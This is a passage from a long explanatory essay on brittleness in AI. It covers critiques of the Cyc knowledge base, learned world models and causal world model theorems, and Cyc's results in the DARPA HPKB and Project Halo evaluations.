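Dreyfus's objection to Lenat's account of analogy has held up better. Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed that a program that finds unexplained similarities between two things should look for more. Dreyfus replies that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways, so the program first needs a way to pick out the similarities that matter. His example, from the philosopher John Searle, is "Sally is a block of ice". Listing the properties of ice does not explain the metaphor. One might say that ice is unresponsive, but so is a bonfire. An engineer who pictures electric current as water faces the same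 problem, because the comparison helps only if she can tell where it fails.

Other researchers wanted programs to look at the world instead of storing descriptions of it. Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT wrote two programs, Pengi and Sonja, that played computer games by responding directly to the current situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, argued similarly for robots. This approach has an advantage in the example of the child and the staircase, where a parent sees the stairs but somebody has to enter them into Cyc. But Dreyfus notes that the programmers of such systems still decided in advance which features could be relevant. Adding a camera therefore doesn't help much with features the programmers didn't prepare for.

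McCarthy thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. In *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990), he proposed that critics of an approach look for the easiest problem it can't solve, and that its defenders then try to solve it. He invited Smith, or someone who shared Smith's view, to supply one. He also argued that logic can represent dependence on circumstances. One can write *holds(s, c)* to state that sentence *s* is true in context *c*, which is essentially what Cyc does with microtheories. Lenat and Guha were blunter, and Yuret quotes them as conceding that "all we're doing is pushing tokens around, but that's all that cognition is".

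If real understanding requires contact with the world, written knowledge alone can't produce it, and Lenat's hope of human-level intelligence was misplaced. But a program can become less brittle without understanding anything. MYCIN would have given safer advice about cholera with a rule about replacing lost fluids, whether or not it understood the word "fluid".

### Theories that were too simple

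Copeland looked at how Lenat and Guha had represented substances, causes, change and contradictions, and found the solutions "disappointingly weak". Cyc treated a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all nuggets, rings, gold teeth and so on. If Copeland's teeth were all pure gold and every other piece of gold in the universe vanished, gold would, by this definition, be the same thing as the set of his teeth. The definition also can't explain why his belt buckle would have been valuable if it had been gold, because the real buckle isn't in the set. Copeland predicted that such mistakes would do little harm at first but would disrupt the system as it grew.

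In a 2022 essay, Lenat concluded that a poor choice of categories only makes a knowledge base longer. He recalled a Japanese project whose designers had first divided everything into things with souls and things without. They put large trees in one group and small trees in the other, so they had to state twice that trees need water and sunlight.

That is a fair answer about trees, but a poor theory of causes can produce wrong answers as well as extra entries. Cyc recorded "X causes Y" as the ordinary statement "if X, then Y" with the label "causal". In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever Y is true, regardless of X.

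Copeland imagines a french fry that Freddie has squashed with a fork. The statement "if Dan's foot came down on the french fry, the french fry got squashed" is true in the logician's sense simply because the french fry did get squashed. A descending foot is also the right sort of event to squash one. Nothing in Cyc's theory of causes forbids labelling the statement as causal, and a program could then reason backwards from the squashed french fry to Dan's foot, as diagnostic programs routinely do from effects to causes. Cyc's staff chose the labels and would presumably have avoided this one, but they would have relied on their own understanding of causes rather than on Cyc's theory.

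A well-known puzzle about change, the Yale Shooting Problem, exposes a more serious weakness. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and fires at Freda's head at point-blank range. Two default rules apply:

- A loaded gun stays loaded unless someone fires it.
- A living thing stays alive.

The natural conclusion is that the gun was still loaded and Freda died, which makes her an exception to the second rule. But a program could equally conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded, an exception to the first rule, and that Freda survived. Each conclusion needs one exception, so the program can't choose between them by counting exceptions.

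Guha proposed that Cyc should prefer the conclusion that requires the fewest changes for which Cyc knows no possible cause. Cyc contained the assertion that shooting someone with a loaded gun causes death. If it contained nothing about how guns become unloaded, it would correctly conclude that Freda died. But Copeland points out that adding the true and ordinary assertion that taking the bullets out unloads a gun makes the system worse, because the tie then returns.

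This doesn't show that every written theory of change must fail. McCarthy thought the puzzle had helped logicians improve their treatment of actions, and Copeland was judging what Lenat and Guha had published around 1990. According to Lenat's 1995 report, the team aimed to represent the common cases of time, causality, substance and contradiction. That is a sensible way to build most software, but it is an awkward defence of Cyc, which was meant to help with uncommon cases.

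Contradictions could in principle do even more damage, because in classical logic a single contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a knowledge base contains both "the gun is loaded" and "the gun is not loaded". The first statement implies that either the gun is loaded or the world ended ten minutes ago. The second rules out the loaded gun, so it follows that the world ended ten minutes ago.

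When Cyc detects a contradiction, it first tries to reject one of the assertions that led to it. If that fails, it compares the two arguments and selects, for example, the shorter one or the one with more of a "causal flavour". Copeland sees three options if this fails too: the system can shut down and wait for a human, set aside every assertion involved, or carry on regardless.

Copeland takes Lenat and Feigenbaum to recommend carrying on when a knowledge base contains a contradiction. They had compared a knowledge base to a group of buttes (steep, isolated hills), where one can collapse without bringing down the rest. Copeland answers that the parts of Cyc share their conclusions, so a contradiction might spread until the system answered yes to every question. He asks readers to imagine this failure in a missile system.

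Copeland probably overstates the danger. The two steps that prove the world has ended can also prove that it hasn't, so a system that gathers arguments on both sides, as Cyc does, would find a tie rather than a firm yes. A contradiction may even be useful, since it is one of the few signs a program can have that something is wrong, and waiting for a human is a form of abstention. Cycorp evidently never accepted Copeland's view, because its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) has a section headed "Embracing Inconsistency in the Knowledge Base".

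### True assertions, false conclusions

True assertions can combine to give a false conclusion without producing a contradiction. The journalist Clive Thompson reported in 2001 that Cyc had concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting into slag. Its staff had correctly entered that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid. Nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape, so Cyc applied a fact about the metal to the statue.

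One assertion fixes the mistake. Given how Lenat's staff worked, they would probably have generalised it to other objects that depend on their shape, such as sandcastles and ice sculptures. But somebody first had to ask about a melted statue to discover the mistake.

In 1991, Paul Wallich described two other blunders. Cyc concluded that everybody in the world was a friend of Lenat's, because everybody in its knowledge base was. Another researcher's program represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward", so when somebody fell into a river, it inferred that gravity fell in too. A separate rule stated that anyone who fell into a river, could not swim and had no friends to rescue them would drown. Since gravity has no arms or legs to swim with and no friends, the program concluded that gravity had drowned.

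A large knowledge base has far more combinations of assertions than anyone could check. One million assertions make about 500 billion pairs, and 25 million make about 312 trillion, so pairs grew 625-fold while assertions grew 25-fold. The two assertions in most pairs have nothing to do with each other or belong to unrelated microtheories, but many conclusions depend on far more than two assertions.

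Uncertainty also builds up when every rule is sound, as in the argument about the daughter's first step. If a conclusion depends on ten default rules that each independently hold in 95 per cent of cases, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent, and the written argument looks the same whether they all hold or not.

Cyc relies on contexts and counter-arguments to catch these failures. How much this helps depends on how many failures they catch. The table assumes that any failed step makes the conclusion wrong, that Cyc abstains whenever it catches one, and that it never raises a false alarm.

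| Failed steps caught | Cases in which Cyc answers | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 78% | 23% |
| 80% | 66% | 10% |
| 90% | 63% | 5% |

With the penalties used earlier for the three invented systems, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of error is below about 9.5 per cent. To stay below that threshold on a ten-step argument, Cyc would have to catch about 81 per cent of failed steps.

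As with the child on the stairs, catching a failure requires both an assertion that describes the exception and a fact showing that the exception applies. In the case of the melted statue, the assertion was missing. Nobody can deliberately write an exception for a situation nobody has imagined, so general assertions written for other purposes would have to cover it. Cyc's answer assumes that they usually will, which is the Breadth Hypothesis again. If they don't, Cyc will catch the fewest failures in unforeseen situations, where catching them matters most.

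Preferring shorter arguments gives some further protection, since three such rules all hold at once in about 86 per cent of cases. If the steps in two arguments are about equally reliable, the shorter argument is more likely to be right. Copeland objects that short arguments are not generally more likely to be right, and offers a two-step proof that the world has ended. He is right that a short argument can be wrong, but his proof starts from a contradiction.

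Yuret blames Cyc's method more than its knowledge. He calls the project's goal respectable, but thinks it suffered from three principles: that all knowledge should be explicit, that it should fit a single uniform framework, and that the system should draw conclusions mainly by deduction. He thinks Cyc's specialised reasoners only reimplement the same general scheme. If he is right, errors like the melted statue are evidence against relying on deduction alone, but not necessarily against writing common sense down. A system that could also predict what happens to bronze in a furnace might have rejected the conclusion without a written exception.

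## The case for learning a model of the world

Some AI researchers think that common sense consists largely of predictions, such as that a bronze statue in a furnace will become a pool of metal, and that machines should learn to make them from experience. (A program would still have to know that a pool of metal is not a statue.)

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known advocates of this view. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a design he proposed as the company's chief AI scientist and describes common sense as a collection of models of what is likely, plausible or impossible. A teenager who has never driven on snow knows it can be slippery and so expects that the car might skid. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving systems of 2022 needed millions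 of examples and simulated trials and were still less reliable. LeCun thinks the difference comes from background knowledge that people begin to pick up as babies, mostly by watching.

Lenat would have agreed with much of this, but he believed a program needed about a million written assertions before it could learn efficiently. LeCun hopes a program can instead get equivalent knowledge by learning to predict video.

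*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a broader case for learning. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. Methods that used ever more computation for search or learning eventually overtook these programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

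Sutton doesn't mention Cyc, but Cyc fits his pattern fairly well. Its staff added assertions at roughly the same rate per person for forty years, while the price of computation fell exponentially. However, his examples are all tasks with a clear score and plenty of material to practise on. They show that learning can beat written expertise on problems like those a program trained on, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so in situations the training did not cover.

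### How a world model chooses an action

A world model takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. Since the outcome is often uncertain, researchers usually write the prediction as a probability, p(s′|s,a), which is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. An agent (a system that acts towards a goal) can use such a model as follows:

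1. An encoder turns observations, such as camera images, into a state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. The agent generates several possible sequences of actions.
3. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. A cost function scores the predicted outcomes.
5. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and starts again.

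Suppose a robot has to carry a tray of glasses across a wet kitchen floor. It gets a penalty of 1 for each second it takes and 100 for dropping the glasses. The table also gives the penalties when the robot carries a vase instead, with 1,000 for dropping it. All the figures are invented.

| Action | Time | Predicted chance of a fall | Expected cost with glasses | Expected cost with vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
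| Walk normally | 10 s | 20% | 30 | 210 |
| Walk slowly | 20 s | 5% | 25 | 70 |
| Go round | 40 s | 0% | 40 | 40 |

The robot should walk slowly across the wet floor with the glasses but go around it with the vase. It can use the same predictions for both loads, so nobody has to write a rule about carrying vases across wet floors.

But the robot can choose badly if its predictions are wrong. If it had practised only on dry floors, its model might put the chance of a fall at 1 per cent. The robot would then estimate a penalty of 11 for walking normally with the glasses, and would set off at full speed without signalling any uncertainty.

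The encoder partly addresses Dreyfus's complaint that programmers decide in advance which features of a situation could be relevant. In a learned model, training selects the features, but it selects those that helped to predict the training data, which may not include the one that matters in a new situation.

### Pixels, abstractions and words

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers apply the term "world model" to many things, including video generators, learned simulators and even systems that only choose actions. What such a model predicts matters a good deal for brittleness.

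Some models predict images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move around in it. It produces 24 frames a second and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that predicting pixels is the wrong goal. A video contains many details that can't be predicted from the earlier frames, and assigning probabilities to all possible next frames is intractable. Genie 3 suggests that a model can get quite far by generating one plausible continuation. But to plan with such a model, a robot would need it to generate falls about as often as they happen in reality.

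LeCun prefers models that predict a compressed representation. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor learns to use the numbers for one stretch to predict those for the next. The encoder can leave out whatever is too hard to predict. Training has to prevent it from leaving out everything, because an encoder that always gave the same output would make prediction trivial.

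Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, works this way. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. The model could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in the training data, picking up and placing objects by planning towards an image of the desired result.

Leaving out detail is also a risk, for both Cyc and a JEPA, because an ignored detail may matter in a case nobody expected. Meta AI's article remarks that a driver does not need to predict the position of each leaf on roadside trees, much as Lenat and Marcus remark that nobody needs to describe each blade of grass at a car accident. In Cyc a person decides what to ignore, while a JEPA learns what to ignore during training.

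Language models predict words, which is mathematically easier because a language has a limited number of words and a model can assign a probability to each. Since people write a lot about what happens when glasses fall on tiles, a language model can often predict the result from a description. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from January 2025, also reasons at length. Its developers rewarded it for correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, and it learned to write out chains of reasoning in which it tries alternatives and corrects its mistakes.

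LeCun doubts that language models can provide common sense. He tells Manyika that experts can correct a model's answers to common questions, but there will always be a long tail of rarer ones where a system that seemed amazingly smart suddenly looks "totally stupid". This is very close to the old complaint about expert systems. He also says developers have to train a language model for every situation it may encounter. That claim is too strong, since current models regularly solve problems that nobody trained them on.

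Sutton raised a different objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. The two predictions often agree, because people often write accurately about what happens. They are most likely to differ in situations few people have written about, which probably include many of the rare ones where brittleness does the most harm.

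### Why a learned model might fail gradually, and why it might not

A learned model has no sharp boundary between the cases it covers and those it doesn't. A neural network tends to represent similar situations by similar numbers, so what it has learned about water on tiles may partly apply to spilled oil. Where MYCIN failed to recognise a new bacterium, a learned model could treat it somewhat like the known bacteria it most resembles, and its advice might get worse only gradually as the resemblance weakened.

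This works only if the network measures similarity in a way that suits the problem. Clear ice looks much like a dry floor, and a model that groups the two together will predict a safe crossing. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) reports that the internal features of world models are often entangled and correspond poorly to the underlying causes, which limits how well the models work in new conditions.

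Learned models can also estimate their uncertainty, and a robot could use the estimate to decide when to stop or ask for help. A JEPA can include an extra variable, and varying it produces a range of plausible predictions. Engineers can train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

LeCun describes another possibility, which uses a score called "energy" that should be low for inputs like the training data and higher for everything else. A high score would then signal that an input is beyond the system's competence. But training has to create this difference in scores. LeCun's example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with the reconstruction error as the energy. If it learned to reconstruct every possible input perfectly, the energy would always be zero and engineers couldn't use it to identify unfamiliar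 inputs. One remedy is to generate inputs unlike the data and train the model to give them high scores. Nobody can generate every kind of strange input, so this remedy also depends partly on foresight.

Ordinary training does not force a model's predictions to be sensible far from the data. Suppose a model learns braking distances from cars travelling at 40 to 60 km/h, and the true distance in metres is the square of the speed divided by 200. A straight line through the two ends of that range is wrong by at most half a metre within it. At 120 km/h the line predicts 48 metres, but the car needs 72. If an engineer trained five models and all of them learned roughly this line, their predictions would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

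Planning can make such errors worse. An agent that searches thousands of possible actions for the one with the best predicted outcome will tend to find actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic.

### What an agent must know to adapt

These arguments leave open whether an agent needs a model of the world at all. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't cope with change through a large collection of habits alone.

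The theorem concerns distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions a system was trained or designed for and those it meets. It measures performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. Its main assumptions are these:

- A finite set of variables, linked by cause and effect, describes the environment.
- The agent makes a single decision that affects its payoff but not those variables, as when a program classifies an image.
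- The best decision depends on how likely the various states of the environment are.
- The agent has low regret under a very large set of shifts. Someone may fix or alter any variable, or choose at random between several such changes, and the agent knows what they did.

Richens and Everitt show that for almost all tasks of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its payoff. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and how strongly. The result excludes environments in which the numbers happen to cancel out exactly. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction is only approximate and may miss weak causes. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it.

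*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that, to keep its payoff high whatever changes, an agent has to take account of everything that influences the payoff, directly or indirectly.

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. A program decides whether to give fluids to a patient it can't examine. Fluids are worth 4 units if the patient is dehydrated and −1 if not, and withholding them is worth 0. The program should therefore give fluids when the chance of dehydration is above 20 per cent.

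We can next describe to the program a series of wards in which some patients have cholera and the rest can't be dehydrated because they are already on drips. If the program is optimal and switches to giving fluids when 25 per cent of the patients have cholera, cholera must dehydrate 80 per cent of those who have it, because 80 per cent of 25 per cent is 20 per cent.

We next describe wards without cholera, in which some patients are dehydrated from heatstroke and the rest are in their usual condition. If the program switches answers when one patient in nine has heatstroke, the other patients must have a 10 per cent chance of dehydration, since 1/9 plus 10 per cent of 8/9 is again 20 per cent. The program has only answered "fluids" or "no fluids", but its answers show that cholera raises the risk of dehydration from 10 to 80 per cent.

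Richens and Everitt give a similar example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

### A written model would do as well

Richens and Everitt's proof depends only on an agent's decisions, not on where its knowledge came from, despite the claim in the paper's title that robust agents "learn" causal models. They also prove the converse, that anyone with the correct causal model can work out the best decision under every such shift. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is small. A correct model written by hand would therefore satisfy the theorem as well as a learned one.

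Cyc is not quite that kind of model. A default rule that cholera causes severe fluid loss would be enough for a typical cholera patient, but not for the mixed wards, where the best decision depends on how often cholera causes fluid loss. Lenat's team had given up recording such numbers because nobody knew them.

Learning has its own difficulty, because data showing that two things occur together usually can't establish which causes the other. From hospital records alone, a program might conclude that dehydration makes people vulnerable to cholera. A person can state the correct direction in one assertion, but a program that only observes would need further assumptions or the results of someone's interventions. LeCun expects machines to learn mostly by watching and less often by acting, but the theorem suggests that acting may be indispensable.

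The two sources of knowledge can also work together. In experiments with several interacting agents, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that giving a learned model the correct causal graph made no direct difference when the model could observe the whole environment. The graph helped when the model could observe only part of it, and when the layout changed.

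The theorem's main limitation for brittleness is that it covers only changes to variables already in the model, not shifts that add new ones. MYCIN had no variable for fluid loss, and the program that diagnosed a car with measles had none for whether the patient was a car. An agent that copes with unannounced changes must know at least as much as one that is told about them, so it still needs a causal model, but that may not be enough. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that infers which shift has occurred, but the paper also treats every shift as a change to an existing causal model.

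The original theorem also assumed that an agent's actions do not change its surroundings, but a robot's actions usually do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to cover such actions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

### Many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in an environment that does not change. The agent can observe everything, and each goal may consist of up to n steps in a given order. The agent's failure rate is at most δ, meaning it achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

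To extract the agent's knowledge, one offers it either-or goals. For example, it may aim for an action to succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or for it to succeed more than 30 times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. Repeating this with other numbers shows where the agent's choice switches, and this point gives an estimate of p, the true probability of success. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

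√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table applies this formula to an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent.

| Steps in the longest goals | Largest error if p is 50% | Largest error if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 4.7 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

An agent that can handle long goals must therefore have a fairly accurate model of common events, even if nobody designed it to have one. But it may know little about rare ones. With goals of 101 steps, the formula allows an agent to treat a 1 per cent chance of falling as zero. The largest possible error drops below 1 percentage point only when goals exceed about 220 steps, and the equivalent figure for a one-in-a-million accident is about 2.2 million steps. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such rare events. They also prove that an agent pursuing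 only immediate results need not have a model.

The 2025 theorem requires less of an agent than the 2024 one. An agent can plan well in a stable environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it needs to know this once someone intervenes on one of them. Good performance on many tasks therefore does not show that a system will cope with changed conditions.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average, which is more realistic. Richens and colleagues had already found in simulations that they could recover a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals. But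 Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *World Models in Pieces* how demanding the original assumption was. They prove that any less-than-optimal agent of a simple kind will exceed any given failure rate below 100 per cent if the goal is long enough and suitably chosen. For example, an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to get a certain step right will succeed only about 37 per cent as often at a goal that requires that step 100 times. Lu and colleagues warn that a gap in an agent's knowledge may go unnoticed until a long plan depends on a rare event.

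They propose to certify an agent's knowledge one event at a time, so that people know which plans they can trust. This is more practical than expecting competence everywhere. However, their procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability of each event. Somebody has to supply that probability, and for rare accidents it is often unknown.

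## How Cyc did on questions its builders had not prepared for

If Lenat's theory is right, a program with Cyc's general knowledge should make fewer serious mistakes on questions nobody prepared for than the same program without it. Outsiders put new questions to Cyc in 1994, in 1998 and in a chemistry project that began in 2002, and learned a good deal about how well it answered. But none of these tests included a run without the general knowledge, so they couldn't show how much it helped.

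Current language models can answer most questions of this kind, so the scores no longer measure what AI can do, but they are still useful evidence about how a large hand-written knowledge base fails.

### A short visit in 1994

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc directly. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), he tested it briefly in 1994 and thought that both its knowledge and its reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them. He said Cyc knew that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, but "it doesn't know that you die ...".

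The gap is striking because the fact about food is much more useful than the fact about soup. A program needs the fact about food to reason about castaways, prisoners, babies and pets. Lenat's staff were supposed to be looking for this kind of general statement.

Still, a short session is weak evidence about a knowledge base with hundreds of thousands of assertions. If Cyc had known 95 per cent of the basic facts a visitor might think of, ten random questions would still have found at least one gap about 40 per cent of the time. Pratt also chose his own questions, and someone looking for gaps will find them faster than someone asking at random.

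The magazine does not record whether Cyc gave wrong answers or no answers, a difference that matters for brittleness. A program with no assertion about starvation might give no answer when asked what happens to a castaway without food. But if it also has the default rule that living things stay alive, it might conclude that the castaway will be fine.

By 2002 Cyc had about three times as many assertions as the version Pratt saw. Pratt did not expect this to help much, because he thought researchers should work on programs' ability to reason instead of filling them with knowledge. Lenat attributed this view to physics envy, and said such researchers were hoping for a formula for human thought that would fit on a T-shirt. Pratt's session could not settle the dispute, because a visitor can't tell whether Cyc failed to answer for lack of an assertion or because the inference engine couldn't use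 the assertions it had.

### A crisis in the Persian Gulf

In June 1998 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a much larger test as part of High Performance Knowledge Bases, a three-year programme that cost $34 million. The programme's organisers took Lenat's argument seriously and cited the Breadth Hypothesis. They gave the example of a program that schedules heavy-lift helicopters but has no information about evacuating civilians. They wrote that this program would be useless in an evacuation, whereas one with a little common sense might even suggest unconventional ways to use the helicopters.

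Two teams built systems to answer an intelligence analyst's questions about an international crisis. The company Teknowledge led one team, which included Cycorp and used Cyc. The defence contractor SAIC led the other, which combined several smaller knowledge bases and reasoning programs. SAIC's team also used Cyc's most general categories, but not the many assertions beneath them.

Two other contractors wrote the questions about an invented scenario in which hostilities between Saudi Arabia and Iran end with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. They released about 100 sample questions months in advance, such as "What risks would Iran face in closing the strait?" They then turned the samples into templates, with slots for the country, the action and whether the question concerned risks or rewards. The templates could produce billions of questions, so nobody could prepare an answer to each.

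The individual questions were therefore new, but they covered a familiar subject. Teknowledge and Cycorp added some 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to Cyc for that year's test. The test was very different from the example of the car with measles, where the builders had not imagined anything like the case.

Each team faced seven batches of roughly 110 questions. The contractors and their experts graded more than 1,500 answers by hand. The table gives the share of each system's answers that received full marks for correctness.

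| Batch | Teknowledge, with Cyc | SAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | nearly 80% | nearly 70% |
| New questions from the templates | about 60% | about 60% |
| The same questions four days later | about 70% | about 70% |
| More new questions | about 60% | about 60% |
| Three batches after a change to the scenario | about 10 points ahead | about 10 points behind |

Both systems did worse on new questions than on the samples. Teknowledge's system, which used Cyc, dropped further and lost its lead of about 10 points over SAIC's. But it answered more questions than SAIC's in every batch. Because this larger set probably included harder questions, equal accuracy is modest evidence in Cyc's favour.

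The lead returned after the scenario changed, which is more encouraging for Lenat's theory because general knowledge ought to help most when circumstances change. However, the contractors released new knowledge along with the change that the teams could use to update their systems. The lead was also no bigger than on the sample questions, which both teams had months to prepare for.

The teams could work on their systems during the four days between a test and its retest. DARPA wanted to measure how quickly people could modify a large knowledge base, but improvement that comes from builders' repairs doesn't show that a system can cope by itself. The repairs did partly carry over, since total scores on the next batch of new questions were about as high as on the retest. But the share of perfect answers fell back from 70 to 60 per cent. The lasting gain probably came mostly from answering more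 questions, although the totals also included marks for explanations and sources.

### A scale that rewarded guessing

The graders gave three points for a correct answer, two for a partly correct one, one for a wrong one and none for no answer. The scores therefore generally distinguished wrong answers from missing ones, but a wrong answer earned more than no answer.

Of the three invented systems that each face 100 unforeseen cases, the one that answers everything and gets 40 wrong would score 220 points on DARPA's scale. The cautious one, with 50 right answers and 5 wrong, would score 155. The cautious system had come out well ahead when errors carried a heavy penalty.

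DARPA's scale makes some sense for an analyst who wants ideas and will check them. The organisers wrote that people often accept a roughly correct answer when the alternative is no answer. But a team that builds for such a scale has no reason to teach its system when to abstain, so the results can't show how well Cyc would have abstained if the scale had rewarded it.

The evaluators marked each answer separately for its correctness, its explanation, its sources and the formal version of the question, and they also looked at the lowest of these marks. The lowest mark matters to a user who would reject an answer for a single fault. Neither system did very well, but Teknowledge's lowest mark was good or perfect about twice as often as SAIC's. Part of this advantage may have come from Cyc's tools for producing explanations rather than from its common sense.

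Stanford Magazine reported that Cycorp "easily won" a 1998 Defense competition for intelligent databases, presumably this one. That fairly describes the number of questions answered, but it doesn't show why Teknowledge won, because the teams differed in staff, software and preparation as well as knowledge. The evaluators compared the teams to students from very different backgrounds. A clearer test would have run Teknowledge's system with the 80,000 new assertions but without Cyc's older general rules.

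### Getting past a broken bridge

The same programme set a problem in military engineering. Given a destroyed bridge or blocked tunnel, each system had to work out how an enemy could get traffic moving again, and what equipment and how much time this would take. Two of the four competing systems, planners from Teknowledge and the University of Edinburgh, relied on Cyc. The others came from the University of Southern California and George Mason University.

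The evaluators tested all four systems on 20 problems, then tested them again a week later. They then changed the scenario and set five problems. After another week, they set the same five again, along with five new ones. They graded each solution against human experts' solutions and gave bonus points when a system's was better.

The systems with Cyc did worse than the others. USC's planner attempted every problem and made some mistakes, while George Mason's attempted fewer and got more of them right. The evaluators rated both as expert-level. Edinburgh's planner attempted only a small share of the problems but was accurate on those. Teknowledge's attempted more than Edinburgh's, but its accuracy varied.

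Detailed knowledge of bridges, bulldozers and riverbanks mattered a great deal in this narrow subject, much as knowledge of chemistry had in Dendral. The result shows that access to the largest store of common sense was no substitute for good specialist rules. It does not refute the Breadth Hypothesis, which concerns what happens when specialist knowledge runs out. USC's planner had also borrowed general categories from Cycorp.

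George Mason's team increased the share of problems it attempted from 47.5 to 80 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy, by adding about 70 per cent more statements to its knowledge base in two weeks. USC's team doubted that this could continue, because each addition may affect what is already there. Once a system includes knowledge about clearing mines, for example, its treatment of how vehicles might ford a river has to be reconsidered.

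When these planners did not attempt a problem, it was often because their builders had decided beforehand to cover only part of the subject. Skipping such problems is safer than guessing, but it is much easier than noticing an unexpected difficulty halfway through a problem.

A third task, identifying military sites from vehicle movements, did not test Cyc because Teknowledge ran out of time to integrate the systems that attempted it. The programme also studied how much existing knowledge the teams reused, but this does not measure how well their systems answered questions.

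### The chemistry exam

Project Halo was the test most like an ordinary exam. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan, hoped to eventually build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. In 2002 it hired three teams for a six-month pilot: Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a team led by the research institute SRI International.

The teams received 50 sample questions and had four months to encode 70 pages of an introductory chemistry textbook. The material came from the Advanced Placement (AP) course, which American school students take to earn university credit.

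Cycorp began with the textbook's general principles, a sensible precaution against tailoring its system too closely to the sample questions. This had mixed success, and Cycorp had to rework much of the knowledge when it turned to those questions. SRI started from the sample questions and worked backwards to the knowledge its system needed to answer them, which turned out to be a large part of the syllabus.

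Vulcan then locked the three systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions. Each team spent two weeks translating the questions from English into its system's formal language, and a committee checked that the translations had neither added nor left out anything that could give away an answer. Vulcan's staff ran the systems. Because the teams could no longer change the knowledge in their systems, this was a much cleaner test than DARPA's.

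Three chemistry professors graded the answers, with one point available for each of 168 parts and another for its explanation.

| Section | Parts | Result for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%, Cycorp slightly above 50% |
| Detailed answers, mainly calculations | 80 | Cycorp slightly ahead |
| Free-form questions, partly beyond the syllabus | 38 | SRI clearly ahead |
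| Whole exam | 168 | SRI slightly ahead of Ontoprise, Cycorp slightly behind both |

Most of the graders gave every system more than 40 per cent for correctness, comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, where the average human score was 2.82. Vulcan had privately set a standard high enough to expose the technology's weaknesses, and had not known whether any team could build a competent system in the time allowed.

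UT Austin's *Project Halo*, a web page from one of SRI's partners, concluded that knowledge systems can be built quickly and perform "very well" on hard, novel questions. "Very well" is generous for scores of this kind, but the systems clearly did more than look up prepared answers. They were also expensive, at roughly $10,000 per page, or about $700,000 for each team's 70 pages.

### A hundred times the knowledge

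Cycorp's knowledge base for the exam was about a hundred times as large as either of the others. It contained 6,000 concepts from the free version of Cyc, another 8,000 from the full version and 1,000 new ones. Ontoprise started from scratch and encoded only chemistry, yet scored slightly higher overall. Vulcan and the teams concluded that Cycorp could not show a measurable advantage from its additional knowledge.

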